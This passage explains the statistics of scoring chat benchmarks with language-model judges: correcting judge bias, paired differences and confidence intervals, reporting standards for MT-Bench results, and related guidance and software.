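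Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that prediction-powered inference performed poorly with very few human labels, sometimes worse than using those labels alone. Most earlier studies had 200 or more labels. Power tuning doesn't fully protect against this, because the researcher estimates the weight from the same few labels. Arawjo's version makes the weight more stable and widens the interval to account for uncertainty about the weight, but Arawjo still sets a minimum of 15 human-rated items per system and recommends at least 30.

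A judge whose verdicts correlate weakly with human ratings adds little information to them. Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes human ratings as informative as about one and a half times as many, and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. Judges may often miss this target on open-ended chat. On 1,293 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the correlation between four judges' verdicts and the human votes was only 0.24. The squared correlation is about 0.06, so even unlimited judge verdicts would make 100 human votes only as informative as about 106. The correlation is low partly because each vote comes from a single visitor and is noisy. On app store reviews, where people and judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, the correlation was 0.82.

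Detecting a small gap still takes many human ratings, even with the correction. With the variances in the example, finding a true gap of 0.2 with 80% power would take about 650 human-rated questions without a judge and about 330 with unlimited judge grades. On MT-Bench, a team that can afford human raters could have them grade the answers to all 80 questions instead. The sampling error would be similar to that of a single judge run, and there would be no judge bias to correct.

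### Corrections for win-or-lose verdicts

Benchmarks that report a win rate can correct it with a method that Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers estimate from human-labeled examples. In a comparison of A and B, sensitivity is how often the judge picks A when people prefer A, and specificity is how often it picks B when people prefer B.

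corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people prefer A on exactly half the questions, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge picks A on 90% of the questions where people prefer A and 30% of the rest, which gives A a win rate of 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%.

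Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these rates, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

Researchers disagree about which correction is better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found that prediction-powered estimates were more precise, both in theory and in simulations. Lee and colleagues reply that these estimates become biased if the share of wins in the human-labeled examples differs from the share in the benchmark, for example because a team labeled the examples earlier for another purpose. Their own correction is still valid in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity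 are the same on both sets.

On Chatbot Arena, though, Lee and colleagues found that their correction was less precise than using the same number of human labels directly for the comparison. This was true for all seven judges they tested, although the gap was smaller for the stronger ones. On AlpacaEval, the correction was more precise with one judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) challenges the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge. "Shared error rates" means the Rogan–Gladen correction used the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity for both models.

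| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was truly better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it significantly behind, and the correction with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction also divides by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, so dividing by it turns an error of 2 points into one of about 22.

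PPI++ did better because it used human-verified labels for each model separately. But its 95% interval in biology, 5.9 to 23.7, still missed the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J for each model before trusting any correction, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between the models. The exact figures apply only to right-or-wrong verdicts on these questions, but a judge that grades on a ten-point scale can also make different errors for different models. Anyone correcting an MT-Bench gap should have people grade both models' answers.

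All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgment is an unreliable gold standard, partly because people have biases, such as being swayed by apparent authority. Random disagreement between raters only widens the interval. But if most raters share a bias, such as preferring longer answers regardless of quality, the corrected gap will include that bias, and no calculation on the same ratings can detect it.

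### Is it enough to claim only what the judge prefers?

A researcher could avoid the problem by making a narrower claim, such as "GPT-4o grades A's answers higher than B's on questions like these". The ordinary paired test is the right one for that claim, and it requires no human ratings. Arawjo accepts uncorrected scores when the judges are the subject of the study, as in research on how different judges rank the same models. Fiedler asks authors to state which quantity they are estimating and whether they have corrected it, which also allows a claim about the judge alone.

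The narrower claim, that this judge gives one model higher scores than another, is statistically sound and can be useful. A team that changes its chat model every week can keep using the same judge and look at the answers whenever the score drops. But the claim is a weak basis for most papers on training methods, which use chat benchmarks as evidence that a method makes answers better or closer to what people want. A method that only made answers longer could earn a significantly higher score from a judge that favors longer answers.

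Researchers without human ratings can at least check for known biases, such as by comparing the lengths of the two models' answers. If the higher-scoring model writes much longer answers, length could plausibly explain a small gap. Similar lengths make that explanation unlikely but don't rule out others, such as a judge's preference for answers in its own style.

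## What should a report of chat benchmark results contain?

A report should give the difference between the models it compares, a confidence interval for that difference, and enough detail about the questions, judge and settings for others to check the result. Most of this takes little extra work once the judge has graded the answers, but few papers include it.

### What papers and leaderboards show now

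Papers usually print a table of averages with the highest in bold. Miller notes that authors don't necessarily test whether the bold result is significantly better than the others. Picking the highest average is risky when there are few questions. Arawjo compared eight prompts on random samples of 20 items, and in 43% of the samples the top-scoring prompt was not the best one on the full set of 120.

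Arawjo also writes that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review those that remained. Of the 445 papers that introduced a new language-model benchmark, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

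The 16% figure doesn't cover papers that use an existing benchmark to promote a training method, which is where most MT-Bench scores are published. Only 17% of the 445 benchmarks used a language model as a judge. The share of papers with a suitable interval may also be lower than 16%. For example, Bean and colleagues credit the paper on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with reporting standard deviations over several runs, but these leave out the variation from the choice of questions.

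The main chat leaderboards show more than most papers do. Chatbot Arena reports a 95% interval for each model's rating, and Miller credits it with popularizing the practice. In 2024 it also used the intervals to rank models. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena-Hard-Auto reports an interval for each win rate, though the intervals look too narrow. AlpacaEval's website lists raw and length-adjusted win rates without margins of error, although its software calculates a standard error.

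None of these leaderboards shows intervals for the differences between models. MT-Bench's original code prints only averages, which may help explain why papers also report only averages.

### What to include and why

| Item | Why readers need it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | A gap of 0.2 is weak evidence with 80 questions and strong evidence with 2,000 | None |
| Standard error or interval for each score | It shows how much the score could change with other questions | None |
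| Paired differences with their own intervals | Separate intervals can't show whether a difference is significant | None |
| Correlation between the models' grades | Readers can use it to check the standard error of the difference | None |
| Judge's name, version and grading prompt | Another judge might give the same answers a score one point higher | None |
| Number of answers per question and judge calls per answer | They show which kinds of noise the margin includes | None to report, but more answers and calls cost money |
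| Temperature and other settings | They affect both the score and the noise | None |
| Every grade, listed by question | Other researchers can test comparisons that the paper left out | Almost none |
| Human ratings of a random sample | They can reveal a judge's bias | High |

Authors who object to the cost can therefore still report nearly everything in the table. They can use a spreadsheet to calculate the standard errors, paired differences and correlations from the existing grades. Those who cannot afford repeated answers or human ratings can state that each model answered each question once and that nobody checked the judge's grades against human ratings.

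When questions come in groups, Miller suggests reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions. For MT-Bench, "80 questions with two grades each" is clearer than "160 questions".

A report should name the judge model, because different judges can score the same outputs differently. In *MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, three models judged whether the same 200 outputs were faithful to their source texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini was the strictest judge on 90% of the outputs, because it often rejected claims that the source supported but didn't state explicitly. The report should also give the model's exact version, since OpenAI has released several versions under a family name such as "GPT-4o".

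The wording of the prompt given to the tested models also matters. In another *MÖVE* experiment, 15 models summarized EU legal documents using three prompts. Changing the prompt moved some models by up to seven places in the overall ranking, mostly in the middle, where scores were close.

Authors should report the temperature and shouldn't lower it just to reduce noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance of the scores is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from randomness in the answers and 1/12 from differences between questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, which removes the randomness but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. A single run is therefore no more precise than before, and averaging repeated answers to each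 question no longer reduces the variance.

Releasing the grades is the best way to cover comparisons that don't fit in a paper. For ten models, a file with ten columns and 80 rows is enough to test all 45 pairs. Authors may have good reason to withhold the questions, but they can still publish the grades by question number. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from July 2026, recommends keeping back part of a test set so that future models can't train on it. MT-Bench's questions are already public.

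### A results table, rewritten

Suppose a paper compares a new training method with two rivals:

| Method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| New method | **8.3** |
| Rival 1 | 8.1 |
| Rival 2 | 8.0 |

The text says that the new method "outperforms both rivals". The table doesn't support this claim, because it contains no information about uncertainty. With invented but plausible standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.6, a better version would look like this:

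| Method | Score (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 8.30 (0.16) | 7.99 to 8.61 |
| Rival 1 | 8.10 (0.17) | 7.77 to 8.43 |
| Rival 2 | 8.00 (0.18) | 7.64 to 8.36 |

| Comparison | Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method − Rival 1 | +0.20 (0.16) | −0.12 to 0.52 | 0.50 |
| New method − Rival 2 | +0.30 (0.18) | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.45 |
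| Rival 1 − Rival 2 | +0.10 (0.17) | −0.25 to 0.45 | 0.50 |

The second table follows a layout that Miller recommends. A note below it could read:

"We trained one model with each method. Each model answered MT-Bench's 80 questions once at the standard temperatures. GPT-4o (version of August 6, 2024) graded each answer once using the standard prompts. We averaged the two grades for each question before calculating the standard errors. This test can reliably detect differences of about 0.5 points or more. All grades are in the supplementary file."

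The claim in the text then becomes:

"The model trained with the new method had the highest score, but its leads of 0.20 over Rival 1 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.52) and 0.30 over Rival 2 (−0.05 to 0.65) were not significant."

The bold type is gone because the data don't establish a winner. The sentence refers to the trained model rather than the method because a single training run can't show how much the method's results vary between runs. It also doesn't say that the methods perform "on par", because the new method could still be half a point better than either rival.

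These intervals treat each comparison separately. A Šidák correction for three comparisons would widen the interval for the largest difference to between −0.13 and 0.73. The conclusion here is the same either way, but authors should say when a result is significant only without the correction.

### Standard errors or confidence intervals?

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses with each score, as is common in other sciences. Readers can turn it into a 95% confidence interval or use it to compare scores from different papers. Arawjo prefers confidence intervals because standard errors assume a normal distribution and encourage overconfident conclusions.

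The choice hardly matters for the difference between two MT-Bench scores, but an interval is better for a single score close to 10 because it can extend further down than up.

An interval written as "7.99 to 8.61" also avoids the ambiguity of an unlabeled "±". If there is room for only one measure, the interval is better for differences because readers can see at once whether it contains zero. Miller's table of differences includes both measures.

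### Ranks or tiers?

A numbered ranking gives every model its own place even when the scores are almost tied. *MÖVE* tested 39 models and calculated a 95% interval for each score. In question answering, the leader's interval overlapped with those of 15 other models, and only two of the 38 adjacent pairs in the ranking had intervals that didn't overlap. For this task and for topic extraction, *MÖVE* recommends performance tiers over exact ranks. In summarization, the leader was alone in its tier.

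Tiers help people who have to choose a model. If 16 models are statistically tied on quality, a public agency can pick the one that uses the least energy or has the best documentation.

But the tiers depend on choices made by the benchmark's makers. *MÖVE* weights its datasets equally, including some very small ones. Weighting them by size would shrink the top tier in question answering from 16 models to four, but it would also reduce the influence of the small datasets built for German public administration.

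*MÖVE* still prints numbered ranks in some of its tables. In a test of knowledge of German parties' positions, two models share first place with an accuracy of 0.671, and the third scores 0.667. That gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, even if all 4,788 positions in the test were independent.

A leaderboard can show tiers and still list the scores. Rank bands based on paired tests are better than tiers based on overlapping confidence intervals, because those tiers tend to group too many models together.

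### Should authors publish small gaps?

Miller suggests calculating the minimum detectable difference to decide whether a benchmark is worth running. If a team expects a gain of 0.1 and the test can detect only gains of 0.5 or more, the money is better spent on a larger test.

The team should publish the result whether or not it is significant, because publishing only significant gaps would exaggerate the gains. Small gaps can also be useful evidence when combined. Suppose a method leads by 0.2 in each of four tests with different questions, and each lead has a standard error of 0.16. No single lead is significant, but their average is, because its standard error is only 0.08. Four papers that all use MT-Bench's 80 questions would provide less evidence, because the same lucky choice of questions could have helped the method every time.

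So a non-significant gap belongs in the results table, with its interval. It doesn't belong in the abstract as an improvement.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. One of the guide's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. According to Arawjo, the draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. A separate NIST report by Keller and colleagues distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions, so authors should also state which of the two their margin of error describes.

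The Canadian AI Safety Institute says that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The interval for a second model that gets 87 right overlaps with this one, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. Overlap alone doesn't prove this, but the conclusion is correct here. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

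The Canadian post also recommends that evaluators disclose the judge's version and prompt, the temperature, how far people checked the automated grades, and any conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest matter for chat benchmarks because researchers who propose a new method usually run the comparison themselves. However, the post doesn't recommend reporting paired differences, so readers of a report that follows all its advice might still be unable to tell whether a small gap is significant.

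The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026). The guide advises evaluators to use power analysis when choosing a benchmark, grade all models with the same criteria and judge, and check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

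### What software calculates by default

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, reports a standard error alongside the average in its built-in scorers. Miller confirmed in 2024 that Inspect uses the correct formula for independent questions, but users have to request the clustered standard error. If they enter MT-Bench's two turns as separate items and don't group them by question, the standard error will usually be too small. Inspect also reports each model separately, so users have to calculate paired differences themselves.

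Arawjo's evalstats, a free Python package released with the 2026 paper, focuses on comparisons. The user provides a spreadsheet with one row for each grade, and the package calculates:

- a 95% interval for each model's score
- the difference between each pair of models, with an interval corrected for the number of comparisons
- an effect size and a corrected p-value for each pair
- rank bands and a short verdict in plain language

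The package enforces Arawjo's minimum of 15 questions. It corrects for the judge's bias only if the user supplies human ratings. This correction requires at least 50 judged questions and doesn't yet work with repeated runs.

The default p-value and interval in evalstats can lead to different conclusions. For grades, the interval estimates the average difference, while the p-value comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can be significant even when the two averages are equal. Authors should base claims about MT-Bench scores on the interval.
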